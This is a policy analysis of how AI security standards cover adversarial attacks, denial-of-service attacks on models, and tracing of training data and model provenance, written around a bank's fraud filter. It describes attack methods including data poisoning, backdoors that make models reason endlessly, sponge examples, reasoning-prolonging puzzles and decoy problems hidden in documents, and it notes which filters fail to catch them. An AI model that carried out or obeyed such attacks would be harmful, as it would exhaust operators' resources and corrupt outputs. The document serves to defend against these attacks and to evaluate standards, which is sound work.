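Provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223 requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" that cause errors or unintended outcomes. This definition describes evasion and also fits prompt injection. ETSI defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, so the provision covers that too. However, ETSI doesn't explain what it means to withstand an attack. The maker of a filter that misses 5% of altered frauds and the maker of one that misses 50% could both claim to comply.

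Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is more practical. Developers, data custodians and system operators must apply "checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs when they design the model, and again when they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning. ETSI's definition of sanitisation includes removing malicious content. The duty depends on their access to the data, so a bank that downloads a finished model without seeing its training text has little to check. The provision focuses on design and revision, and it isn't clear whether it applies to each letter or payment that arrives afterwards.

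For open-source material, the same provision refers readers to clause 5.2.2, which covers infrastructure and has nothing specific on open source. The provision on sensitive data has an equally unhelpful reference to clause 5.2.3. The two references may have been swapped, since clause 5.2.3 would suit open-source material better and clause 5.2.2 would suit sensitive data better.

Several other provisions help with particular attacks:

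- Developers must publish hashes for the model components they release, which exposes later tampering (5.2.4-1.2).
- Developers and operators must re-run evaluations on any released model they plan to use (5.2.3-3).
- A system's permissions on other systems must go no further than its function requires, which limits the damage from prompt injection (5.1.2-6).
- Operators should analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including the effects of data poisoning (5.4.2-2).
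- Operators should be able to restore a "known good state" (5.2.1-3.1).

The last of these is difficult. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, and by then the bank may not know which of its earlier models was clean.

In prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC divides the measures against data poisoning (clause 10.1), model poisoning (10.2) and evasion (10.3) into the five steps named in the AI Act. For a bank that faces poisoned payment data, they might look like this:

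1. Prevent: accept labelled payments only from shops that the bank has vetted.
2. Detect: look for groups of new accounts whose payments are suspiciously alike.
3. Respond: stop retraining and warn the staff who rely on the filter.
4. Resolve: remove the false payments and retrain from an earlier version.
5. Control: limit how many training examples any one shop can contribute.

The word "control" is easy to misread because in ISO/IEC 27002 it means any security measure. CEN-CENELEC uses it for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time, and the draft's clause on model poisoning adds "Impact limitation" to the heading.

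Clause 10.5 applies the same five steps to model flaws, the only item in the Act's list that isn't itself an attack. For example, the fraud filter might score every payment in an unfamiliar currency as honest. A fraudster who discovers this flaw doesn't need to poison anything or search for a misleading input.

Clause 10.6 covers threats related to generative AI, including large language models, in about a page at most, with no separate headings for the five steps. That leaves little room for prompt injection, which the draft defines in both direct and indirect forms, and any other threats to these models. The Act's list doesn't mention prompt injection, although the entry for inputs designed to make a model err could include it.

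According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on all four attacks (data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and prompt injection) and on output injection. One clause discusses how mitigations interact with threats and with each other. An annex covers federated machine learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Poisoning is a particular concern there because no participant can inspect the others' training data.

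ISO27001security criticises the standard's emphasis on detecting attacks, since some protections work whether or not anybody notices the attack. The criticism matters most for back doors and hidden instructions, which are hard to detect. For example, a model without permission to issue refunds can't issue one, even if the bank never finds the white text in the letter.

### Whether the defences are mature enough to standardise

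In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues argued that the technology in some areas was not yet mature enough to fully define new standards. They named evasion, the measurement and certification of robustness, and the poisoning of machine-learning models as subjects of active research. They also said that research results were often not comparable, so it was unclear what worked under what conditions.

Defences that stop known attacks often fail once attackers adapt to them, and OWASP reports that attackers can craft inputs to get past anomaly detectors. In 2025, Souly and colleagues were still calling for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned documents. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 is unlikely to make results comparable between companies, because each company chooses its own perturbations and thresholds.

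Immature defences are a stronger argument against fixed pass marks than against requirements. A committee can require companies to restrict what a model can do and to check incoming data, even if no one yet knows which defence against prompt injection will succeed or how to fully prevent poisoning. ETSI adopted both requirements less than three years after the ENISA survey appeared. The survey also acknowledged that committees could draft first standards in some areas and update them as research progressed, which is roughly what has happened with ISO/IEC 24029.

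CEN-CENELEC accepts in Principle 3 of prEN 18282 that techniques "cannot be equally mature or available" for every type of system, so providers may justify an alternative where a technique isn't reasonably attainable. For example, if the maker of a large medical-imaging model can't certify a useful robustness radius, it could instead restrict who can submit images and have a doctor check every result.

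This flexibility allows CEN-CENELEC to publish a standard without requiring every provider to use a technique that may soon be obsolete or may not suit its system. The provider also has to record its reasons, so an authority can challenge them. The word "reasonably" is a weakness, because a provider could describe an expensive technique as unattainable, and without comparable research results an assessor would struggle to show that the cheaper alternative is worse. Principle 3 also appears in the introduction, which doesn't normally contain requirements, so assessors may disagree about how much weight to give it.

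### Coverage grades

The grades for prEN 18282 are again based on its headings and definitions, and those for ISO/IEC 27090 on ISO27001security's description.

| Attack | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 (draft) | ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weights altered after release | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Back door in a pre-trained model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
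| Evasion | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Direct prompt injection | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

ISO/IEC 24029-3 contains many requirements but gets only 2 for evasion. The draft requires a company to test its network against the perturbations it has chosen, but says only that adversarial robustness "can be measured", so the company could leave out deliberate attacks.

EN 304 223's scores of 3 for direct and indirect prompt injection depend on ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection by name only in the introduction, and a grader who required the term in a provision would give 1 for the indirect form and 0 for the direct one.

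ETSI requires companies to assess the AI-specific risks of external components and to re-run evaluations on released models. Back doors still score zero because neither provision describes a hidden trigger, and a company could carefully meet both requirements without finding one. Companies that build on somebody else's model are the most exposed because they usually can't check its training data.

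## Availability: inputs that exhaust or disable a model

An attacker can stop people from using a model without stealing its secrets or changing its answers. The familiar way is to flood a server with requests until it can't keep up. Network operators respond by counting requests and blocking the busiest senders. Some attacks on machine-learning systems get past this defence because they need only a few requests, each of which takes far more computation than usual.

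### How a single input can deny service

The simplest case is a malformed input that crashes the software around the model or uses up its memory. Suppose a bank accepts photographs of disputed receipts, and someone uploads a file of less than ten megabytes that unpacks into a plain white image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels. At three bytes a pixel, the image needs 7.5 gigabytes, and a server with less free memory may crash before the model runs. Ordinary software has the same weakness, and the remedy is well known. The bank can read the image's dimensions at the start of the file and reject anything too large.

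A sponge example is harder to reject because it is a valid input of normal size. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Sponge Examples* after observing that two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. In their example, a language model splits the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens, the same word with one typing error into seven, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes into 16. The model also runs again for each token of its answer, so an attacker looks for short inputs that lead to long outputs. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an attacker can increase their energy use by choosing inputs that produce fewer zeros.

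An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input will make the model do more computation. Without the weights, the attacker can send random inputs, time the responses, combine and alter the inputs that took longest, and repeat. With these methods, Shumailov and colleagues often made language models use 30 times as much time and energy. One 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft Azure's translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on image models was weaker. This kind of attack would have little effect on a fraud filter that does the same arithmetic on every payment.

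Tampering during training can also cause the extra work. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* that an attacker who controls only a few of the updates to a model's weights can make it run more slowly and use more power on every input. This could happen if a company outsources training. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a back door that makes a model keep reasoning until it reaches its output limit, which was 4,000 tokens in the experiments. Defences against poisoning and back doors therefore matter for availability too.

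### Prompts that keep a model reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps depends on the question. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. They also trained a small predictor to estimate the length of the reasoning from the target model's internal state. Each estimate took about 0.2 milliseconds, whereas running the target model on every puzzle would have slowed training more and more as the puzzles got better.

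They tested the puzzles on ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and compared them with ordinary questions:

| Prompts | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1,158 |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning questions) | 4,268 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 11,926 |
| ReasoningBomb puzzles of up to 256 tokens | 18,759 |

The averages hide large differences between models. The puzzles produced 30,924 tokens from MiniMax-M2 but 6,783 from GPT-5 and only 2,688 from Kimi-K2, which the researchers class as an ordinary language model. The developers of the three commercial models have since released successors, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison with legitimate questions. A mathematics problem already uses about ten times as many tokens as a factual question, and the attack uses only 1.6 times as many as the mathematics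 problem, so a long calculation is poor evidence of an attack.

Filters did little better. On one target, Qwen3-32B, Liu and colleagues combined a check for unnatural text with a second language model that looked for signs of an attack in the prompt and the start of the answer. Together these checks caught 1.6% of the puzzles, but every prompt from two older methods, one of which produces gibberish.

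The attacker doesn't have to send the prompt directly. Liu and colleagues also tested an earlier attack called OverThink, which hides demanding decoy problems in documents that a model reads. At the bank, a customer could put such a problem in white type in a letter, and the model would work on it when an employee asked it to summarize the letter. Limiting the customer's requests wouldn't prevent this, because the request comes from the employee. OverThink was less consistent than the puzzles. It made GPT-5 generate 11,301 tokens on average, more than the puzzles did, but had almost no effect on Kimi-K2.

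### Attacks on cost

If a system's owner pays for computation, an attacker can run up the bill without slowing the service. OWASP calls this "denial of wallet". Suppose the bank rents a language model at €10 per million generated tokens. At the averages in the table, 100,000 short factual questions would cost €1,158, and 100,000 attack puzzles would cost €18,759. Where users pay a fixed monthly subscription, the provider pays almost all the extra cost.

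Cost attacks don't fit neatly into the definition of availability. A service that answers promptly is "accessible and usable on demand" while its owner loses money. Availability fails later, if the budget runs out or the owner switches the system off to stop the losses. CEN-CENELEC's definition of an incident includes events with the potential to compromise availability, so a large enough cost attack probably counts, but a small, steady one may not.

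### Why limits on request counts fall short

Let p be the share of requests that come from attackers, and let each of these cost k times as much computation as a normal request. If the total number of requests stays the same, the load on the server, relative to normal, is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × k = 1 + p(k − 1)

| Attackers' share of requests (p) | Cost of each (k) | Load | Attackers' share of computation |
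|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1.19 | 17% |
| 5% | 20 | 1.95 | 51% |
| 5% | 4 | 1.15 | 17% |

Suppose 100 shops use a bank's language model, and each sends its limit of ten requests an hour. If one shop's requests each take 20 times the usual computation, the total load rises by 19%. If five shops send such requests, it rises by 95%. In both cases, every shop stays within its limit and the bank's request count is unchanged.

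The damage depends on how much spare capacity the bank has. A server that normally runs at 60% of its capacity would go up to 71% in the first case, and customers would hardly notice. In the second case, it would need 117% of its capacity. Each hour would then add about ten minutes of unfinished work, so after six hours a new request would wait about an hour.

Liu and colleagues found similar proportions when they simulated a server with eight graphics processors that handles one request at a time. With responses limited to 32,000 tokens, attack prompts took up 20.7% of computing time when they made up 1% of requests, 48.3% at 5%, and 64.3% at 10%. At 10%, the server handled half as many requests per minute from honest users. On average, an attack prompt took 16 to 26 times as much computing time as a request from an honest user. However, the honest users asked only short factual questions,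 which makes the attack prompts look more demanding by comparison. Commercial servers also usually process many requests together, so the effect on a real service could be quite different.

Limiting the work per request, instead of the number of requests, reduces the load that attackers can add. If a limit brings k down from 20 to 4, the same attackers raise the load by only 15%, as the third row of the table shows. In the simulation, a limit of 4,000 tokens reduced the attackers' share of computing time from 64.3% to 27.4% when they sent 10% of the requests. But it would also cut off many answers to honest requests, since the competition problems took almost 12,000 tokens on average.

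The limit also has to apply to the right stage of processing. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on the work that enters a computationally intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. For example, a car's camera system first proposes boxes that might contain objects, then compares the boxes to remove duplicates. If it compares every pair, 100 boxes require 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes require about 50 million. An attacker who fills the image with phantom objects can overload this stage, and limiting the final list to 50 objects doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Similarly, a limit on the length of a language model's answer does little if it doesn't cover the model's reasoning.

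Gu and colleagues also point out that the model's answers may stay correct during an attack, so a company that monitors only accuracy may not notice it. Whether a slower model causes a failure depends on the rest of the system, including its spare capacity, time limits, and how it handles late answers. A one-second delay is a nuisance in a chatbot but could be fatal in a car that has to brake for a pedestrian.

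### What the standards demand

CEN-CENELEC includes availability in the definitions of prEN 18282. The definition of an attack includes an attempt to "disable" an asset, and a note on cybersecurity risk lists availability alongside confidentiality and integrity. But the scope and the headings of clause 10 omit availability, as does the AI Act's list. The headings of clause 11, on testing, cover poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and "model or algorithm exploitation", then composite and red-team testing. None mentions exhaustion, delay or loss of service.

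A maker would have difficulty classifying sponge examples as adversarial attacks. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example by the "significantly different and unwanted behaviour" it causes. Taking 30 times as long is unwanted, but the definition is limited to small changes, and a ReasoningBomb puzzle isn't an altered version of anything. The Act's wording also requires the model to make a mistake, and a model that gives the right answer too late hasn't made one in the usual sense.

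ETSI EN 304 223 requires more for recovery. System operators must tailor their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems (5.2.1-3). Developers and operators must also create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan (5.2.2-5). These duties apply whatever caused the outage, so they help against attacks nobody foresaw. They help less against an attacker who can resend the same input as soon as the system restarts.

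Provision 5.1.2-2 requires systems to withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure", a description that fits malformed inputs well. ETSI doesn't mention sponge examples, long reasoning or runaway costs in the standard, and its example of a rate limit (5.2.2-2) serves other purposes. Provision 5.4.2-4 recommends monitoring performance over time for changes that could affect security. An operator who measures response times and computing costs would probably notice an attack, but ETSI doesn't specify what to measure.

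It is less clear whether ISO/IEC 27090 covers exhaustion. ISO27001security names about eight of the standard's dozen or more threats. None of those is an exhaustion attack, but one of the others could be. Annex B, on "AI-specific versions of conventional attacks", would be a natural place for it, since a sponge example is essentially an AI version of denial of service. OWASP contributed text to the standard, and its own guide has a section on resource exhaustion, which makes some coverage more likely. But in August 2026 OWASP still described its two controls for this threat as "not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards". ISO/IEC 27090 came out two months later, so that note may refer only to standards already published.

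### Whether other standards and controls fill the gap

CEN-CENELEC has a reasonable argument for leaving availability out. prEN 18282 is limited to risks specific to AI, and companies already have standards for keeping services running. ISO/IEC 27031 gives guidance on preparing IT systems for disruptions to a business, and ISO 22301 sets requirements for managing business continuity in general. A bank that follows them decides how long each service may be down, arranges a substitute and rehearses the switch. If the fraud model fails, the bank could go back to simple rules, such as blocking large payments from new devices. This fallback works equally well after a power cut, a software error or an attack.

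The argument is convincing for floods of traffic and for malformed inputs, which engineers can handle as they would in any other software. It is weaker for sponge examples and long reasoning. If the bank's substitute is a second copy of the same model, the same prompts will slow it down too. A service that slows gradually may never meet the bank's definition of an outage, so nobody activates the plan. A cost attack may cause no outage. Continuity standards limit the consequences of an attack, but the bank still needs to cap the work that one input can cause.

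The general security standards don't clearly require such a limit. ISO/IEC 27002 has a control on capacity management, but a bank can have ample capacity and still let one request use too much of it. OWASP finds no control in ISO/IEC 27002 for rejecting inputs designed to exhaust a model. It also finds no control, other than monitoring, for limiting the resources that a single input uses.

OWASP's guide recommends checking inputs for suspicious content, such as excessive size, and limiting the resources available to each input. For AI agents, which can call other programs and run for hours, it recommends fixed limits on computing time, memory, network traffic, tool calls and total running time. The surrounding platform, not the agent, should enforce these limits, and it should stop the agent and record the event when the agent reaches one. OWASP warns that rate limits can be impractical,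 and this warning extends to systems that dispatch ambulances or prioritise patients, where delay does the most harm.

The gap exists even though defences such as these controls are known. Shumailov and colleagues already proposed a limit on worst-case computation in 2020. But OWASP's guide is voluntary, and a maker can't claim conformity with a European standard by following it.

The full text of prEN 18282 may also cover exhaustion better than its headings suggest. Clause 10.5 deals with model flaws, and a model that writes 30,000 tokens about a short puzzle arguably has one. If so, the test for "model or algorithm exploitation" in clause 11.7 could include exhaustion. Clause 10.6, the short clause on generative AI, could also mention long reasoning. Annex A gives examples of AI-specific threats, but it is informative, so an example there would create no duty. Even if one of the main clauses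 mentions exhaustion, a maker who works through the headings could easily miss it.

Reviewers could have raised the omission in the summer of 2026, when the draft was out for comment. The OWASP AI Exchange's contributors page credits 17 people with an "EU AI Act standard review in summer 2026", and one of them with leading a review of the AI Act security standard. The timing and description fit prEN 18282, though the page doesn't give the standard's number or list the reviewers' requests. People familiar with OWASP's guide would have had good reason to ask about resource exhaustion. If they did, the committee can still add it to the next version.

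### Coverage grades

The grades for prEN 18282 are again based on its scope, headings and definitions. Those for ISO/IEC 27090 are ranges because ISO27001security's list of threats is incomplete.

| Threat | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 (draft) | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed input | 3 | 0 | 0–2 |
| Sponge example | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |
| Prompt that prolongs reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |
| Cost attack | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |
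| Loss of service from any attack | 3 | 1 | 0–2 |

Slowdowns planted during training have no row of their own, because they are a result of poisoning or a back door.

EN 304 223 scores zero for sponge examples and prolonged reasoning because ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack concerns what the model produces, not how much computation it uses. A model given a sponge example can still produce a good translation, but six seconds late. These zeros are debatable. A generous grader could count a long delay among the definition's "unintended outcomes" and give a 3. The case is strongest for a prompt that keeps a model reasoning until it reaches its limit without answering.

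## Tracing where data and models came from

A bank that finds a back door, a leaked customer record or a planted slowdown in its model needs to know where the problem came from and which other models share it. Bezombes and colleagues therefore describe traceability as an issue that "cuts across most threats". Quality standards such as ISO 9001 help the bank trace its processes, including who approved a release, but are less useful for tracing the data and the model. Data come from many sources and change before they reach the model, and the model may contain components from other companies or open-source projects.

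The ENISA survey is inconsistent about whether the problem lies with the standards or with the companies. Its summary reports that existing standards "seem not to address" the traceability and lineage of data and AI components. Its conclusions call the subject "covered well in various standards or drafts" but "largely unaddressed in practice". Both statements could be true, because the two examples in the conclusions, ISO/IEC 42001 and the ISO/IEC 5259 series, were still drafts in March 2023. The difference matters because new standards can fill gaps in existing ones but won't help if companies ignore what they already have.

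### What lineage has to record

Lineage works like a family tree. Web pages, datasets and models are the members, and every step that turns one into another links a parent to a child. An investigator needs these records:

- **Source:** the address of a web page, or the supplier of bought data.
- **Date:** when the developer copied the data, since a page can be clean on Monday and poisoned on Tuesday.
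- **Transformations:** any filtering, translation, labelling or removal of duplicates.
- **Training run:** which version of the data, code and settings produced which weights.
- **Third-party components:** ready-made models and software libraries, with their versions.
- **Descendants:** models that somebody made by fine-tuning or compressing this one.

Investigators can trace a misbehaving model back to the cause, or trace a bad page forward to the datasets and models it affected. Tracing back is easier because the record for each dataset or model only has to list the sources it was made from. That record can't list datasets or models that don't exist yet, so tracing forward means searching everybody else's records.

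The longer the chain of sources behind a dataset or model, the less likely its record is to be complete. If companies independently record each link 90% of the time, a five-link chain has a complete record only 59% of the time.

### What EN 304 223 requires

ETSI's Principle 7 requires developers and operators to follow secure software supply chain processes but does not define them. An operator may use a poorly documented model if it justifies the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier existed. It must also assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share the justification with end-users. The bank can therefore conform to the standard while running a model of unknown origin.

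ETSI's Principle 8 requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where the data came from and how the model uses them. ETSI only recommends recording each page's address and the time of copying, although it calls these details the "minimum" and says they let developers check whether a reported attack reached their datasets. A developer could therefore claim to conform by writing "public web crawl, spring 2026". For data that aren't public, Principle 8 only recommends listing the sources.

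Two other provisions in the standard go further. Developers must keep an audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts" (5.1.2-3). Developers, operators and data custodians must also keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them (5.2.1-1), which would probably show what data went into each model. But the standard only recommends that developers give their documentation to the companies that use their models, so a complete record may never reach those companies.

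The audit trail must cover prompts, but logging changes to system prompts (5.2.4-3) is only recommended. Such a log is useful because a new system prompt can change a model's behavior without changing its weights or their hash.

### Standards for managing data and components

ISO and IEC have now published both of the standards that ENISA named. Part 1 of the 5259 series, which ISO/IEC (2025) lists as a European standard, includes data provenance among its basic concepts. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality in organisations of any type and size, but it does not define a "detailed process, methods or metrics" (ISO/IEC, 2024). A company that records every web page and one that records only the name of each dataset might therefore both conform. Part 5, published in February 2025, covers governance and is for the people who direct an organisation. It leaves process requirements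 to the other parts (ISO/IEC, 2025).

ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, after the ENISA survey. Its annex of controls works like the one in ISO/IEC 27001. One control requires a documented process for recording where data came from, throughout the life of the data and of the AI system. Others require the company to document the data and tools that a system uses. These controls supply much of the text that ENISA said was missing. But the company designs the process, so a customer can't tell from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whether anyone could look up a particular page.

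ETSI published a report on the traceability of AI models, TR 104 032, in February 2024. It is purely informative and sets no requirements. Much of it concerns ownership. One way to watermark a model is to build in a backdoor by training it to give a known response to secret inputs, so that its owner can later recognise a stolen copy. A watermark could also identify models derived from the original whose makers kept no records, provided it survives their changes. ETSI discusses attacks that remove watermarks or evade ownership checks, so the absence of a watermark wouldn't prove that a model wasn't copied or derived from another.

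### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. When someone finds a flaw in a library, companies can search their SBOMs to see which products use that library. SPDX and CycloneDX are common SBOM formats, and both have begun to add fields for AI.

Governments have supported the idea for several years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA called in 2023 for SBOMs to include AI models and their data. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept in June. Detailed guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed on 12 May 2026 and contains 50 elements in seven groups. These elements supplement the general ones for software, which CISA's *2026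 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. The G7 elements are voluntary, and the agencies state that the elements don't create requirements or standards.

The elements for datasets include their origin, collection method, processing steps and hash. Those for models include the producer, a hash and a description of lineage, such as predecessors and known derivatives. The guidance includes timestamps for the bill of materials, the system and the model, but not for datasets.

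The dataset hash is also of limited use for finding a bad page, because a single hash of a large file doesn't show what the file contains. A hash tree would work better. To build one, the developer hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. With 260 million documents, 28 hashes totaling less than a kilobyte are enough to prove that a particular document belongs to the set. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the same structure to recheck only the changed parts of a model.

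Most public models lack the information that a useful bill of materials would need. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, each with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool to generate a bill of materials from each model's public page and files, then counted which fields it could fill:

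| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Known technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, but this overstates how well the models were documented. Twenty of those points are for fields such as the format's name and serial number, which every file had. Some of the low figures may be too low, because eleven fields, including intended use, were empty for every model, which suggests that the tool missed some information that was there. The researchers generated the files themselves, so the study doesn't show how many publishers supply a bill of materials. A publisher who fills in the dataset field may give only the dataset's name, which doesn't help anyone find a particular page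 in it.

### What a valid hash or signature proves

EN 304 223 requires developers to publish hashes so that others can "verify the authenticity" of model components. A hash can't do this alone, because if an intruder replaces both the model and the hash displayed beside it, the two will match. *Caleta* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking local models, notes that the comparison is only as secure as the way the user obtained the expected hash.

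A digital signature addresses this weakness. The publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key, and knows whose it is, can confirm that the files are the ones the publisher signed.

The main specification for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a signing tool for models of any size and format in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the specification two months later. The chip maker NVIDIA reports that it signs every model it hosts in its catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype that signs models automatically when users upload them to Google's Kaggle site. These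 announcements come from people promoting the method and don't measure its use. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, but before the specification existed. ETSI doesn't list the OpenSSF specification among the references in EN 304 223.

A successful check can prove quite different things:

| Check that succeeds | What it proves | What it leaves open |
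|---|---|---|
| Hash from the same web page as the file | The download isn't damaged | Whether an intruder replaced both |
| Hash from a trusted channel | The file is the one released | How the publisher made it |
| Signature of the original publisher | The holder of the key approved these files | Whether the training data were clean |
| Signature of someone who converted the model | Who vouches for the converted file | Whether it really comes from the original |
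| Rebuilding the converted file from the original | The conversion was honest | Whether the original had a back door |

Many people run models converted by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The conversion, often done by someone other than the original developer, creates a new file with a different hash, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

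A user could repeat the conversion and compare the hashes, but only with a full record of how the converter did it. Liu and Tsai (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026) looked for such records in the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained model files, none recorded the computing environment, such as the compiler and its settings. For 148 of these repositories, the original weights and any calibration data were available, so usually only the details of the conversion were missing.

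Those details affect the weights. Some computers calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. This tiny difference can change the scale the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored weights. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get different hashes.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, and the publisher's description was enough for only one. When they added the rounding setting and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. The zero out of 198 therefore reflects missing records rather than a limit on what can be reproduced, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the environment. Turning off the combined rounding made the tested conversions agree across both types of processor, except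 for one small discrepancy in two files. This change had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they checked.

### Following one poisoned page

Suppose the bank summarises customers' letters with a language model that a hobbyist quantised from a well-known developer's model. The developer had trained its model on a public web crawl compiled by another organisation. On 10 March, somebody reports that a forum page contained poisoned text from 1 to 5 February. The table traces the page through five links in the supply chain, assuming that everyone who builds or runs a model claims to follow EN 304 223.

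| Link | Question | Required record | Where the requirement stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page to crawl | Did the crawler copy the page in those five days? | Where the developer's public data came from | The developer can name the crawl without listing pages or times |
| Crawl to training set | Did the page survive filtering? | An audit trail for datasets | No record for individual documents |
| Training set to original model | Which models used this version of the data? | An inventory of assets and their connections | The developer may keep it private |
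| Original to quantised model | Who has adapted the model? | The hobbyist's own inventory | Nobody has to tell the original developer |
| Quantised model to bank | Does the bank run an affected model? | The bank's inventory | The hobbyist only "should" pass on documentation |

Tracing is least reliable at the two ends of the chain. If the developer recorded addresses and times, a search for the forum page takes seconds. If the developer recorded only the name of the crawl, it has to get the original crawl from the compiler, assuming the compiler still has a copy, and search that. Principle 8 applies mainly to developers, so an organisation that only compiles data has no clear duty to help.

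The warning may also not reach the bank. Developers must tell operators about security threats they can't resolve (5.1.3-2), but a developer who lets anyone download its weights doesn't know who the operators are, and the hobbyist may never have heard of EN 304 223. If the bank kept the name and hash of the file it downloaded, it can at least look for warnings about that file, but the hash won't match anything in a warning about the original model.

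ETSI's disposal rules could also break the chain. A developer that retires a model must securely delete the "applicable data and configuration details" (5.5.1-2). This protects confidentiality, but the standard doesn't explicitly require developers to keep lineage records while the model's descendants are still in use. If the developer had retired its model in February, it might have deleted the list of pages before anyone reported the forum.

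Even a complete chain shows only that the bank's model descends from one trained on the page. The poison may not have worked, since a successful attack may take hundreds of documents. The bank would still have good reason to test the model, restrict what it can do or replace it. Without the chain, the bank can't confirm the problem or rule it out.

### Coverage grades

These grades measure whether a document calls for a record, not whether it counters an attack. The table has no columns for prEN 18282 or ISO/IEC 27090 because those documents are organised by threat.

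| Record | EN 304 223 | G7 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Source of public training data | 3 | 2 |
| Address and date of each web page | 2 | 0 |
| Changes to datasets | 3 | 2 |
| Datasets used to train each model | 3 | 2 |
| Parent of an adapted model | 3 | 2 |
| Descendants made by other people | 0 | 2 |
| Hash of each released model | 3 | 2 |
| Signature covering the model's hash | 0 | 2 |
| Changes to system prompts | 3 | 0 |

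ISO/IEC 5259-3 and ISO/IEC 42001 can score up to 3 for records about data, because both contain requirements. Neither can score 4 as long as companies design their own processes. TR 104 032 can't score above 2 for anything.

Several of ETSI's grades of 3 depend on the broad duties to keep an audit trail and an inventory. The grade for prompts is the least certain, because a grader who gave more weight to the specific advice on logging changes would make it a 2. The G7 guidance gets a 2 for signatures because it recommends signing the bill of materials, which contains the model's hash.

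The hash comes closest to a 4, since two hashes either match or they don't. But ETSI doesn't specify which algorithm to use or how to publish the hash so that an intruder can't replace it. The G7 agencies recommend an algorithm approved by a relevant authority, but only as voluntary guidance.

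## Tests, pass marks and the competence of assessors

Testing a fraud filter is harder than comparing two hashes. A useful testing standard has to specify which attacks to try and how many may succeed, and assessors need the skill to carry out those attacks.

Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023 that standards didn't fully reflect the inherent features of machine learning, especially in metrics and testing procedures. One such feature is that errors are normal. An accounting program that adds €20 to €30 and gets €51 has a fault, but a tester learns almost nothing from a single fraud that a fraud filter misses. To judge the filter, the tester needs a rate, such as recall, and a minimum acceptable value for it.

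A rate measured on some inputs may not hold for others, because a tester can't try every input or find the weak spots by reading the weights. Random tests measure how a fraud filter does on average, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose one variation in 10,000 gets a certain fraudulent payment past the filter. A tester who tries 1,000 variations at random has about a 90% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who uses the filter's scores to guide the search may find one much sooner.

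A test of resistance to evasion would get the full coverage grade of 4 only if the standard settled several details:

- **The measure:** for example, the share of altered frauds that the filter still blocks.
- **The attack:** the method, the largest permitted change, the number of attempts, and what the attacker knows.
- **The data:** which payments the tester alters, and how many.
- **The limit:** the lowest acceptable share, and how certain the tester has to be.

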